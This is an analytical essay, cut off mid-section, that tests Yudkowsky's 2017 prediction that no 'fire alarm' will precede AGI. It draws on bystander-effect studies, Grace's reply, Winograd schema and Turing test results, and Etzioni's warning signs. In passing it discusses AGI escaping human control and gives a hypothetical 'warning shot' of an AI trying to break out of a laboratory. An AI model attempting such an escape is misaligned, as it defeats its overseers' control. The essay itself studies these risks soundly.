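# Has the Prediction of No Fire Alarm for AGI Been Borne Out?

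## What the 2017 essay argued and predicted

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, though definitions vary widely in how much they require. Researchers have worried for decades that such a system could escape its builders' control. Alignment is the attempt to prevent this by making AI systems pursue the aims their builders intend. In the 2010s most of the field thought AGI was distant, and many researchers thought it was too early to work on alignment and expected to start once AGI was closer.

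Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, thought this was a bad plan because it relied on a signal that would never come. MIRI published his argument on 13 October 2017 as *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Three days later, in its *October 2017 Newsletter*, MIRI repeated the choice he had given readers between acting while they still felt uncertain and failing to act until it could no longer do much good.

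### The smoke-filled room

The essay's title comes from a social psychology experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley described in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They had students fill in questionnaires in a room, then let smoke in through a vent. Some students sat alone, some sat in groups of three in which nobody knew what was coming, and some sat with two actors who had been told to ignore the smoke. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. Somebody reported it in three of the eight groups of three, and one of the ten students who sat with actors reported it.

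Yudkowsky gives the same figures but makes one small error. He describes the lone students and the actors as later variations, though all three set-ups were part of the same experiment. If anything, he understates the result for groups. If three people each had a 75% chance of reporting smoke and did not influence one another, at least one would report it about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). In the experiment, someone reported it in 38% of the groups. Only one of the 24 students in those groups reported the smoke in the first four minutes, before the room became unpleasant.

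Yudkowsky reads the experiment as a case of pluralistic ignorance, in which people hide their worry because others, who are also hiding theirs, look calm. Latané and Darley leaned towards a slightly different explanation, that seeing others stay calm persuades each person that the smoke is harmless. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts reviews their evidence in *Beyond fire alarms*, the most thorough reply to Yudkowsky's essay. Grace (2021) reports that students who had stayed in the room said afterwards that they had ruled out a fire. They had taken the smoke for steam, air-conditioning vapour or artificial smog, and two thought it was a gas meant to make them answer truthfully. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room.

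Latané and Darley argue that a calm crowd changes people's beliefs about whether there is danger, whereas Yudkowsky argues that it makes them afraid to show alarm. The interviews don't show which explanation is right, because someone who is afraid of looking silly may well convince himself that the smoke is steam.

Yudkowsky wrote that he had read a number of replications and that the effect was blatant. Direct repeats of the smoke study are hard to find. A reader who commented on *Beyond fire alarms* had searched for them and found no peer-reviewed ones, and a filmed rerun that Grace describes never became a paper. There is a large wider literature on the bystander effect, the tendency of people to help less when others are present. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 effects from more than 7,700 participants and found an average of g = −0.35, meaning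 that the presence of others lowered helping by about a third of a standard deviation. By the usual conversion to odds, an effect of that size would lower a response rate of 75% to about 61%, a much smaller drop than the fall to 10% among the students who sat with actors.

So the effect is real, and the smoke study is an extreme case of it. Fischer and colleagues also found it weaker in emergencies that people saw as dangerous, and weaker with ordinary bystanders than with actors playing calm. Both findings suggest that the presence of others would inhibit people less over AGI than it did in the smoke study. But their favoured explanation for the first finding is that people recognise dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly, and Yudkowsky expects that clarity to be missing with AGI.

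### Why an alarm differs from smoke

The students in the room could all see the smoke, but none of them knew how the others interpreted it or what they would think of someone who left. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm removes this doubt by creating common knowledge: everyone knows there is reason to leave, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. People can then leave without losing face.

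Yudkowsky supports this by comparing a fire alarm with smoke coming from under a door. He could not remember a single alarm in his life that had turned out to mean a real fire, so an alarm must be weaker evidence of fire than the smoke. Yet people leave more readily for the alarm. If doubt about the fire were what held them back, they would leave more readily for the smoke. He concludes that people misread their own hesitation, which feels like uncertainty about the danger but is really worry about what others will think.

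Yudkowsky offers a test for the same mistake about AGI. Someone who puts the chance of AGI within some number of years at 50%, and feels that this is too uncertain to act on, imagines that everyone else gives the same odds and agrees on what to do at those odds. The probability has not changed, so if the reluctance disappears, uncertainty about dates was never the obstacle. The test can mislead, because some precautions work only if others join in, and a person may sensibly hold back from those until others agree. But it works for the case he had in mind, a researcher who could start useful work alone and keeps putting it off.

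In these terms, smoke is evidence that AGI may be near, though people can still reasonably dispute it. Yudkowsky expected smoke but ruled out an alarm.

### The case against waiting

His reasons begin with a comparison he credits to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If telescopes showed an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it at once. Anyone who thought it too early to act should at least give a schedule of what to start and when.

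The essay then gives two historical examples. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argues that not seeing how to do something feels the same whether it is two years away or fifty, so the feeling carries almost no information about the date. People also said flight was fifty years away when it really was. Two anecdotes, picked because the experts were wrong, cannot show how often experts make this error, but they do show that people who are about to succeed can make it, which is all he strictly needs to show.

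Next, he argues that progress depends on the best-informed people in a field, while most forecasts come from people with average knowledge. Three months before the first reactor ran, Fermi no longer thought it was decades away, because he had access to all of the project's results. Physicists outside the project had learned nothing new. Yudkowsky accepts that insiders might see AGI coming a year or two ahead, but argues that outsiders couldn't tell them from the enthusiasts who had been announcing great things all along.

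The essay also argues that tools improve. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years back a single computer science graduate would have to go to be able to do, in a week, anything the whole research community could do with neural networks at the time. The most common answer was five years. He argues that researchers who call AGI distant because their work is hard are judging the future by present tools. Their work will keep feeling hard, because nobody pays an expert to do what has become easy. He compares them to Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of net energy from the atom as "moonshine" in 1933, when physicists still had to split atoms laboriously by hand.

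Yudkowsky's last reason is that confident statements that AGI is far away are not based on any model. He cites a panel of well-known researchers who fell silent when he asked what AI would certainly be unable to do in two years, and a survey whose respondents gave dates decades apart depending on how the question was worded. He argues that someone with a model good enough to rule things out for ten years should find it easy to rule something out for two years.

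That does not quite follow, because a forecaster may be unable to say which tasks AI will master next and still have grounds for thinking that mastering all of them will take decades, just as we can predict July's average temperature more confidently than Thursday's weather. But the forecaster should be able to state those grounds, and Yudkowsky complained that he had never seen anyone do so. He made the same complaint about confident claims that AGI is near.

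The essay's argument relies on what Yudkowsky calls the law of continued failure. His example is a country that protects every bank account with a nine-digit password, stored unencrypted. He argues that the country will not become careful after thieves steal a hundred million of these passwords, because a country capable of learning that lesson would not have built the system. By the same reasoning, institutions that dismiss a danger thirty years away will not respond well to an uncertain sign that it is five years away. This is the weakest part of the essay, because Yudkowsky asserts the law and illustrates it with only one case, which he doesn't name. The password is the US Social Security number, and the credit bureau Equifax had announced the theft of more than a hundred million of them only a month before the essay appeared. It was too soon to know what the country would learn from the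 theft, and institutions do sometimes improve after disasters.

### Deep Blue, AlphaGo and adverse selection

Yudkowsky also argues that even a great feat of AI may not settle whether AGI is near. Nobody knows in advance how hard a task is for a machine, so the first impressive tasks that AI achieves will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overrated, and which turn out to yield to a simple method. He calls this adverse selection, an economics term for when the items on offer are systematically worse than average.

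To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose experts rate ten tasks at 100 on a difficulty scale, but the true difficulties run from 55 to 145 in steps of ten. A machine at level 60 can do only the easiest task, but observers who trust the ratings will conclude that it is at level 100.

Yudkowsky's own example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Some people had expected that chess at this level would require real progress towards AGI. But Deep Blue's methods were of little use for anything else, so he says the lesson was mostly about chess. By contrast, AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had recently beaten the best human players at the board game Go, looked to him like the product of fairly general techniques applied to a particular game. He took it as a sign that existing methods would go further than he had thought, but he did not know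 whether it meant AGI within ten years, and thought that nobody else knew either. People could still say in public that Go had proved easier than expected.

The essay does not mention a limit to this argument. Adverse selection justifies a large discount for the first milestone achieved on a list, but the discount shrinks as more are achieved, and by the end it becomes an upward adjustment. In the example above, a machine that has done nine of the ten tasks must stand at 135 or higher, and the ratings now understate its ability. An observer who discounts the ninth success as much as the first will therefore underestimate the machine.

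Yudkowsky also considered what leading researchers had said would convince them that AGI was imminent: seeing how to build it with the tools they had, no longer finding their work difficult, or being impressed by an AI's intelligence in ways that still seemed magical. He thought none of these could come early enough to serve as a warning, and that an AI that met the last condition would already be an AGI.

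### The six predictions

The later part of the essay contains six predictions that events can support or undermine. The quotations below are from Yudkowsky, and the last column gives the kind of observation that would count against each prediction.

| | Prediction | In Yudkowsky's words | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No unmistakable sign that everyone knows and agrees on will come before a running AGI. | "no fire alarm that is not an actual running AGI" | A sign, before any running AGI, after which former sceptics and the wider public treat it as settled that AGI is near |
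| 2 | At no time before the end will people be able to call AGI imminent, and act on it, without fear of looking foolish. | "without fear of looking stupid or frightened" | A period in which scientists, executives and politicians do both, at some cost, and nobody of standing mocks them |
| 3 | After each breakthrough it will remain unclear how many more AGI requires. | "we still won't know how many more breakthroughs are needed" | Experts converge on a short list of missing pieces, and the list proves right |
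| 4 | Heads of major AI research groups will still be publicly dismissing the danger when AGI is nearly complete. | "will still be writing articles decrying the folly" | Most heads of leading groups warn of catastrophe in public during the last stretch |
| 5 | Any general panic will rest on bad reasoning, concern minor dangers and be unrelated to real timelines. | "by coincidence, based on terrible reasoning" | Widespread alarm about loss of control or extinction, set off by real advances, at a time when informed forecasts are shortening |
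| 6 | Saying that AGI is 10 to 15 years away will become respectable only very near the end, if at all. | "socially acceptable to say that maybe AGI is 10 years off" | Such forecasts are respectable for many years and AGI still does not arrive |

Yudkowsky was more confident in some of these predictions than in others. He stated Predictions 1 and 2 without qualification, and Prediction 5 with almost none. He hedged Prediction 3 with "probably", and near the end of the essay he acknowledged that some future event might change the situation in a way he could not foresee. Predictions 4 and 6 come from a story about a flood of startling research papers in the last years before AGI, which he said he had made up for concreteness and was too specific to be likely. A failure of Prediction 4 or 6 should therefore count against him less than a failure of Prediction 1.

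Prediction 1 cannot fail if "everyone" means every person alive, since somebody will always disagree. It seems fairer to judge it as we would a building's fire alarm, which works if leaving becomes the normal thing to do, even if a few people stay at their desks. Yudkowsky also gave rough dates, predicting that there would be no undisputed and socially accepted sign ten, five or two years before AGI. A sign that everybody recognised a month before AGI would contradict the prediction's wording but leave most of its practical point intact.

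Prediction 3 assumes that progress so far in AI research gives no information about how much remains. Rolling a twenty-sided die until a one comes up works this way. The expected number of further rolls is 20 at the start, after fifty failures, and just before the roll that succeeds. A forecaster who says 20 each time is making no mistake. If AI research is like this, researchers can't learn from any breakthrough how many more are needed. The prediction would fail if each breakthrough also taught them something about what was still missing.

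The end date also affects scoring. Predictions 1 and 2 could fail on any day but cannot be fully confirmed until an AGI is running. Predictions 4 and 6 concern the period just before AGI, and nobody can be sure they are in that period until it ends. We need the later evidence to judge whether this makes the predictions as a whole too hard to falsify.

Yudkowsky also put a "significant chunk" of probability on there being little sign of AGI "outside a Manhattan Project until Hiroshima", meaning that a secret project would build it and the world would find out from its effects. He took this scenario seriously because he considered it simple, while every more detailed story needs several separate things to come true. He gave no number and did not forecast that AGI would arrive in secret, but years of openly released systems would still count somewhat against the scenario. If it happened, Prediction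 1 would come true trivially, because people would have nothing to dispute beforehand.

### Grace's reply

Grace agrees with about half of the essay, including its claim that people show less concern about risks when others are watching. But she doubts that fire alarms work the way Yudkowsky describes, even for fires.

In the filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm was also ringing, and the participant surrounded by calm actors still stayed in the room. Grace also cites the 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, which killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some diners reportedly wanted to finish their meals. She acknowledges that some of this evidence is weak, and part of it is tweets by people ignoring alarms that may well have been drills.

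Controlled studies support her better than her anecdotes do. In *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, Kinateder and Warren (2016) set off a fire alarm for 150 people, each tested alone in a real room or a virtual copy of it. Compared with a control group, participants were more likely to leave when a bystander responded to the alarm and less likely when a bystander ignored it. In the experiment in *Pedestrian behavior during evacuation from road tunnel in smoke condition*, a bus stopped inside a tunnel and smoke gathered around it. The passengers talked about the smoke but stayed in their seats, even after a siren alarmed them. The first got up only after a recorded voice told them to go to the nearest exit.

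These results damage one step of Yudkowsky's reasoning. He assumed that people hesitate when they see smoke but not when they hear a fire alarm, and inferred that they hesitate out of embarrassment. If they also hesitate when they hear alarms, and look to their neighbours in both cases, the contrast he relied on is much weaker.

Grace thinks fire alarms do several more modest things. They wake people who are asleep, give a cautious person something to point to other than his own nerves, carry the authority of a building manager or fire brigade that nobody wants to argue with, and make an unbearable noise. Most of these effects come in degrees, and so does concern about large risks. In her view, that concern grows as evidence accumulates and as a few people speak up early despite the embarrassment. She could find no single alarm in the history of climate change, the ozone hole or recombinant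 DNA, but people worried about all of them and acted on some.

Grace also doubts that fear of looking frightened is the right explanation. In an earlier experiment by Darley and Latané, participants heard someone in another room apparently having a seizure. They were slower to help if they believed others could hear it too, even though those others could not see what they did and so could hardly judge them for it. Many acts that show no fear, such as wearing a cape or correcting a professor's equation, also feel just as awkward in company. Grace suspects that walking out of a group is an implicit bid for the others to follow, and that people dread the bid failing.

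She proposes a thought experiment to tell the two ideas apart, in which someone leaves the smoky room saying "I'm just an unreasonably cautious person". Saying this should make it harder to leave if people fear looking frightened, but easier if they fear making a failed bid for leadership. She offers only her intuition that it would be easier, and the research has not settled the matter. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, a review of the field, lists both possibilities: the passivity of others may lower the danger that people perceive, or it may lead them to set their own judgement aside.

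Grace's critique weakens the essay's explanation based on embarrassment and its picture of people unable to act until an alarm sounds. It does not weaken Prediction 1. Grace says she is agnostic about whether an alarm for AGI will come, and if alarms hardly exist for any risk, we should expect none for AGI. A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms* added that natural alarms may be rare, and that this may be exactly why societies did so badly over Covid-19, the Challenger disaster and Chernobyl. The objection has force against Grace's optimism, but it also makes Prediction 1 less of an achievement, because a forecast that would hold for nearly every danger reveals little about AGI in particular.

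Yudkowsky and Grace disagree about something that later events can test. Yudkowsky expected opinion to stay roughly as it was in 2017 until very near the end. Grace expected evidence and concern to keep rising in steps, and speaking up to become socially easier as more people did it. If events follow Grace's pattern, Prediction 2 could weaken gradually without any single event refuting it.

Grace and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether anyone could make a fire alarm for AGI. Grace points out that people built real fire alarms, and others agreed beforehand what to do when they rang. She suggests choosing measurable benchmarks for AI in advance and getting authoritative support for what should happen if AI reaches them. She also says that a statement of concern from Stephen Hawking is closer to a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because a respected person is taking responsibility for the judgement.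 Yudkowsky had expected any such proposal to fail because people wouldn't agree on it, and the next person to write one would say something completely different.

### Fire alarms and warning shots

AISafety.info's *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes fire alarms from warning shots, which people often confuse when discussing AGI. A fire alarm concerns what AI can do and usually involves no damage, whereas a warning shot involves an AI system behaving dangerously, for instance by trying to break out of a laboratory. The site's example of a fire alarm is an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, provided people widely agreed beforehand that human-level reasoning would follow soon after. Without that agreement, the medal would be a milestone and at most a sign that AGI might be near, but not a fire alarm.

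Usage of "warning shot" varies. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* gives a broad sense, which covers any event caused by AI that arouses concern, and a narrow sense, which requires something like mass death. An escape attempt that engineers stopped in time would count only in the broad sense. The topic page on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, is stricter still and reserves the term for a global catastrophe that makes people take later ones more seriously. The same page links a fire alarm to common knowledge that a technology is dangerous, whereas Yudkowsky wrote mainly about common knowledge that AGI is near. One can exist without the other, since the public might agree that AI is dangerous while disagreeing by decades about when AGI will arrive, or might agree that AGI is close and look forward to it.

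A warning shot could in principle set off a fire alarm if it were so clear that everyone drew the same conclusion and knew that everyone else had too. In 2017, Yudkowsky did not predict whether AI would cause harmful incidents. He and Nate Soares later called that a hard question in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They were more confident that the world is not prepared to make full use of such incidents if they happen.

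## Winograd schemas and the Turing test

The 2017 essay reports one forecast precise enough to check, made by a member of a conference panel that Yudkowsky questioned. Most of the panel had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said that a robot would not put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other named the Winograd schemas, a language test on which programs had recently scored 50 or 60%, and felt quite confident that nobody would reach 80 or 90% within two years, "regardless of the techniques people use".

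### How a schema works

Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed the test in 2010 and named it after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recount its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They include Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who helped to create the test, and Vid Kocijan, who wrote one of the first programs to do well on it.

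A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two. The best-known pair begins with "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large." Readers take "it" to be the trophy. When "large" is changed to "small", they take "it" to be the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so choosing correctly seems to require some knowledge of how objects fit into containers.

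A program gets one sentence of the pair, picked at random, and must identify what "it" refers to. A program that ignores the changed word, for example by always choosing the nearest noun, gets one sentence right and the other wrong, so on average it does no better than guessing. People mostly score between 90 and 96%.

Levesque also ruled out pairs that a program could solve by counting which words tend to appear together. A sentence about a racecar that zoomed past a school bus because it was going so fast would not qualify, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. He thought these rules would make his test harder to cheat at than the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Chatbots had done well on that test by joking and dodging questions.

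### The forecast and the scores

Yudkowsky did not name the conference, but he mentioned that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was there, which fits a meeting at Asilomar in California. The programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists Hassabis on a panel about human-level AI on 7 January 2017 and Yudkowsky among those attending. But Yudkowsky wrote in October 2017 that the forecast had one year left, which better fits New York University's "Ethics of AI" conference in October 2016, where he gave a talk that MIRI listed in its newsletter. The two years therefore ended between October 2018 and January 2019.

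Kocijan and colleagues collected most of the scores below. The "full set" is the 273 sentences on which researchers usually report results. The November 2016 score comes from *Commonsense Knowledge Enhanced Embeddings for Solving Pronoun Disambiguation Problems* (2016) and is for a related test that uses ordinary sentences from books and newspapers instead of matched pairs. The June 2018 score comes from Trinh and Le's *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (2018).

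| Date | Method | Score | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Best entry in the only contest ever held | 58% | 60 related pronoun problems |
| November 2016 | Neural network using common-sense databases | 66.7% | Related pronoun problems |
| 2017 | Neural network trained on causes and effects | 70% | 70 hand-picked sentences |
| 2017 | Another neural network of the same kind | 52.8% | Full set |
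| 2018 | Hand-written rules and searches for relevant facts | 57.1% | Full set |
| June 2018 | Several language models combined | 63.7% | Full set |
| **October 2018 to January 2019** | **The two years end** | | |
| February 2019 | GPT-2, with no training on such problems | 70.7% | Full set |
| May 2019 | BERT, trained further on pronoun problems | 72.5% | Full set |
| June 2019 | RoBERTa, trained further on schemas | 89.0% | Separate, unpublished schemas |
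| November 2019 | RoBERTa, trained further on about 40,000 crowd-written problems | 90.1% | Full set |

The forecast held. When the two years ended, the best published score on the full set was more than 16 percentage points below 80%. The first score in the range the forecast had ruled out came in June 2019, five to eight months after the deadline, on a separate collection of schemas. The first such score on the full set came in November 2019, ten to thirteen months after the deadline.

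Yudkowsky suggested in October 2017 that the panellist might be getting nervous, because a big breakthrough had followed within months of the panel. As an example, he cited a paper reporting a score of 70%. This seems to be the result that Wikipedia's article *Winograd Schema Challenge* describes as 70% on 70 manually selected problems. Programs tested on the full set in 2017 scored barely above chance, so the panellist had less reason to worry than Yudkowsky supposed.

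One correct forecast is some evidence against the essay's suggestion that the panel had no model of progress. But the forecast would have been wrong if the panellist had said three years and two months. The software company Nuance offered $25,000 for a score above 90%, and nobody came close in 2016. The 2018 contest never took place. Scores on the full set rose by 26 points in the 17 months after June 2018, and a program passed 90% in 2019. Yudkowsky had argued that even good researchers can see only a year or two ahead, and the history of the schemas fits that claim well.

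### Why the test's makers disowned it

Kocijan and colleagues write that the makers of the Winograd schema test had believed a solution would open the way to machines capable of tasks thought to be unique to human intelligence. By 2022 the makers thought the test was easy for people and easy to mark, as they had intended, but did not measure common sense.

One of the reasons they give is that some sentences contained verbal giveaways. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired, and people write about repairing roofs much more often than about repairing trees. A 2018 check found giveaways like this in 37 of the 273 sentences. These giveaways can't explain much of the rise in scores, though, because a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57%.

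A 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues, which Kocijan and colleagues discuss, is more damaging. The study attributed the models' high scores to lax marking, leftover flaws in the sentences, and knowledge from the models' training data. When Elazar and colleagues corrected for these, the scores fell sharply. Other researchers found that even when models chose the right answer, they often could not pick the right explanation for it from a list.

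Kocijan and colleagues trace all this to the test makers' mistaken assumption that a machine would have to use common sense to work out what "it" refers to, as people seem to do. A language model trained on enormous amounts of text could find the answer by learning patterns in how people write.

Some researchers had predicted this. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the test would lead to ultra-clever brute-force techniques and no understanding. Two months later the language researcher Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student could probably solve the test, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he wrote his program.

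The episode supports Prediction 3, that each breakthrough leaves it unclear how many more are needed for AGI. Researchers had reached a target that some of them had thought would lead to common sense, and Kocijan and colleagues concluded that reaching it was "not even guaranteed to be progress" towards solving the larger problem reliably. The episode is weaker evidence about Prediction 1, that no unmistakable sign will come before a running AGI. Science journalists had covered the test, but it was never well known outside AI, so few people would have seen success on it as an alarm.

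### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950 as a way to decide whether a machine could be called intelligent. In its standard form, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to seem human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person.

Other versions of the Turing test are easier for a machine to pass. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman made headlines as the first machine to pass, after ten of thirty judges took it for human in five-minute conversations. Levesque and his colleagues regarded it as an example of what was wrong with the test. In a 2024 experiment, interrogators talked to one witness at a time and judged OpenAI's GPT-4 human 54% of the time. This format is easier for the machine because the interrogator can't compare it with a real person. In three-party tests, interrogators had spotted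 older language models more than 90% of the time.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports on the three-party version, run with 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited online. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes. Participants played 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

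Some of the models received only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who writes very short messages, uses some slang and never ends a sentence with a full stop. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

| System | Judged human, all games | Students | Online participants |
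|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona passed clearly in both groups. The case for Llama is weaker because it rests partly on the students' results. They picked the real person 55% of the time, which is above chance but not by a statistically significant margin.

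The 73% is odd if the test measures how well a machine imitates people, because a perfect imitation would leave interrogators guessing and score 50%. At 73%, they were noticing a real difference but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. They seem to have had a fixed idea of how an AI writes, and the bored teenager didn't match it. Some interrogators also chose ELIZA because they found it sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI.

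Jones and Bergen reply that tricks of style cannot fully explain the result, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. That is a fair point about conversation, but it doesn't make the test a much better measure of intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the best reasons for judging a witness human was that the witness didn't know something. Jones and Bergen themselves conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and that no single test of intelligence could be decisive.

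The result does not depend on English or on American students. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges in Finland played 36 games against a language model. Their final answers were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder. With so few games, though, the judges could have had a fairly large advantage that went undetected.

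### A muted reaction

According to AISafety.info, many people had proposed feats such as passing the Turing test and winning at chess and Go as signs of imminent AGI, but not many drew that conclusion once AI achieved them. The Turing test is better evidence for Prediction 1 than the schemas are. It was probably the test most likely to serve as an alarm without anyone organising it, because people had been discussing it for 75 years.

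The reaction may have been muted partly because AI never passed the test on any particular day. Turing left many details open, including who the judges should be, so people could argue about which result counted. Goostman's supposed pass had already made such claims less impressive. The public had also been talking to ChatGPT for more than two years when Jones and Bergen published their result, so few people can have been surprised that a chatbot could pass for a person for five minutes. Jones and Bergen suggest making the test harder with longer games, expert judges and rewards for correct answers, so anyone unconvinced by the standard version can still ask for a harder one.

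The muted reaction among experts reflected doubts about the Turing test that were decades old. Philosophers had objected since at least the 1960s that judges are easily fooled, and Levesque designed his schemas partly because he thought the test was too easy to game. Programs beat the schemas in 2019 but did not pass the three-party Turing test until 2025.

Yudkowsky also seems to have overestimated how hard conversation would be for AI. In his invented story about the last years before AGI, sceptics were still pointing out that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation with a human. This counts only slightly against him, since he didn't think the story likely, but it is the same error he warned others about.

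### Easy tests or a moving standard

Researchers may have dismissed these milestones because they learned that the tests were easier than they had thought, as Yudkowsky's argument about adverse selection would lead us to expect. Or they may have changed the standard once machines had met it.

The early warnings favour the first reading. Hofstadter did not change his standards later, because he had said in 2011 that a machine could pass without understanding. Nor did the philosophers who distrusted the Turing test in the 1960s. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) likewise objects that a machine can exploit weaknesses in both tests without human-level intelligence. The programs that scored 90% on the schemas in 2019 were plainly not close to AGI.

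Statements from the time give the second reading some support. In 2018, Trinh and Le wrote that their system, which scored 63.7%, showed "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge". Four years later, when scores had passed 90%, Kocijan and colleagues saw little evidence that such models could reason with common sense consistently. However, these were different people, and opinion in a field can seem to shift even if nobody changes their mind, because enthusiasts may speak up before a milestone and sceptics after it.

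Davis and Morgenstern had argued for the schemas as a test of common sense, but after programs passed, they publicly withdrew the claim and explained why. They suggested that it might work better to ask a machine free-form questions about a long document, or to give it a new task in words. Chatbots now answer such questions and carry out such tasks every day. Davis and Morgenstern never promised to accept this as proof of common sense, but anyone who still says that AI has no common sense needs a reason that isn't in the 2022 paper.

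Both readings leave out how the machines passed. The machines used a fairly general technique, as they had for Go, rather than a narrow one like Deep Blue's. Without any special training on schemas, GPT-2 scored 70.7% and its successor GPT-3 scored 88.3%. Both models may have seen some of the schemas, which had been on the web for years, but that can't explain RoBERTa's score of 89% on unpublished ones. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that the 2021 criticisms dealt only with models specially trained for the task.

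The Turing test followed the same pattern. Goostman's makers built it to chat, and it could do little else, whereas GPT-4.5 was a general-purpose model that needed only about a page of instructions to play a teenager.

The sceptics were therefore right that the tests were easier than they had looked, and that passing them did not show common sense or general intelligence. But the results still mattered, because large language models were a much more general technique than anything that had attempted these tests before. Somebody who asked how the machines had passed could have noticed this in 2019 or 2020. As Prediction 3 says, this would not have told them how far the technique would go.

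### Claims that AGI is already here

By early 2026, some writers thought that AGI had already arrived. In a January newsletter, *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) writes that it has, and that nobody will ever know exactly when. He bases his argument on the word "general". As the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes him, earlier systems such as AlphaGo each had one purpose, whereas training on huge libraries of human writing made language models able to do a vast range of things. According to a summary in Computing – thinking out loud, *Robin Sloan- AGI is already here!*, he dates AGI to GPT-3, which came out in 2020.

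Another essay, *AGI is Here*, appeared about two weeks after Anthropic and OpenAI released new models on 5 February 2026. It uses the standard its author would probably have set for an AGI in 2018, which was the ability to think and reason in new ways, make plans that nobody had made before, and achieve goals. It concludes that the new models qualify.

The obvious reply to Sloan is that a general system isn't necessarily a good one, and an AGI has to succeed at tasks as well as attempt them. GPT-3 would attempt almost any written task, but it did many of them badly. Kocijan and colleagues mention that it failed on an example from a 1972 study of common-sense reasoning. Sloan's argument is stronger for the models of 2026 than for GPT-3, but it doesn't show that they can do everything a person can.

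*AGI is Here* sets a more demanding standard, but its author is recalling in 2026 what they would have said in 2018. Memory is a poor guide to this, and words like "think" and "plan" can be interpreted in many ways. Even a standard written down in advance can turn out to be the wrong one, as the makers of the Winograd schemas discovered. On the other hand, people who deny that AGI is here should be able to name tasks that would change their minds. If they can't, Yudkowsky's complaint about the panel applies to them too.

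If Sloan is right, AGI arrived without any sign beforehand that everyone agreed on, which fits Prediction 1. Yudkowsky allowed for one exception, because he thought a running AGI would serve as an alarm. But if AGI has been running since 2020, or even since early 2026, it has not served as one, because people still dispute whether it exists. This would be only a minor victory for Yudkowsky, because his essay was about machines that might escape human control, while Sloan writes in his title that he feels fine.

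## Oren Etzioni's 2020 list of warning signs

Yudkowsky complained in 2017 that nobody had given an account of a fire alarm for AGI, and he doubted that people would agree on one. In February 2020 Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published such an account in MIT Technology Review, titled *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*.

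Etzioni did not believe it was. He thought fear of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was distracting attention from unemployment, privacy and fairness. In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), a conversation with the institute's co-director John Etchemendy, he said he had grown tired of the argument between people who thought AGI was a long way off and those who said it could come in five years. He wanted "trip wires", events that would show that AI was much closer than people had thought. He also called them canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of bad air. If none of these events happened, the danger would remain hypothetical, and decades or even centuries away.

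### The four canaries

Etzioni ruled out two popular candidates for warning signs. He thought victories at Go, poker or the video game Quake 3 showed little, because human engineers had framed the problem and designed the solution. He also thought passing the Turing test would come too late to be a warning, since a machine that passed it would already have human-level intelligence.

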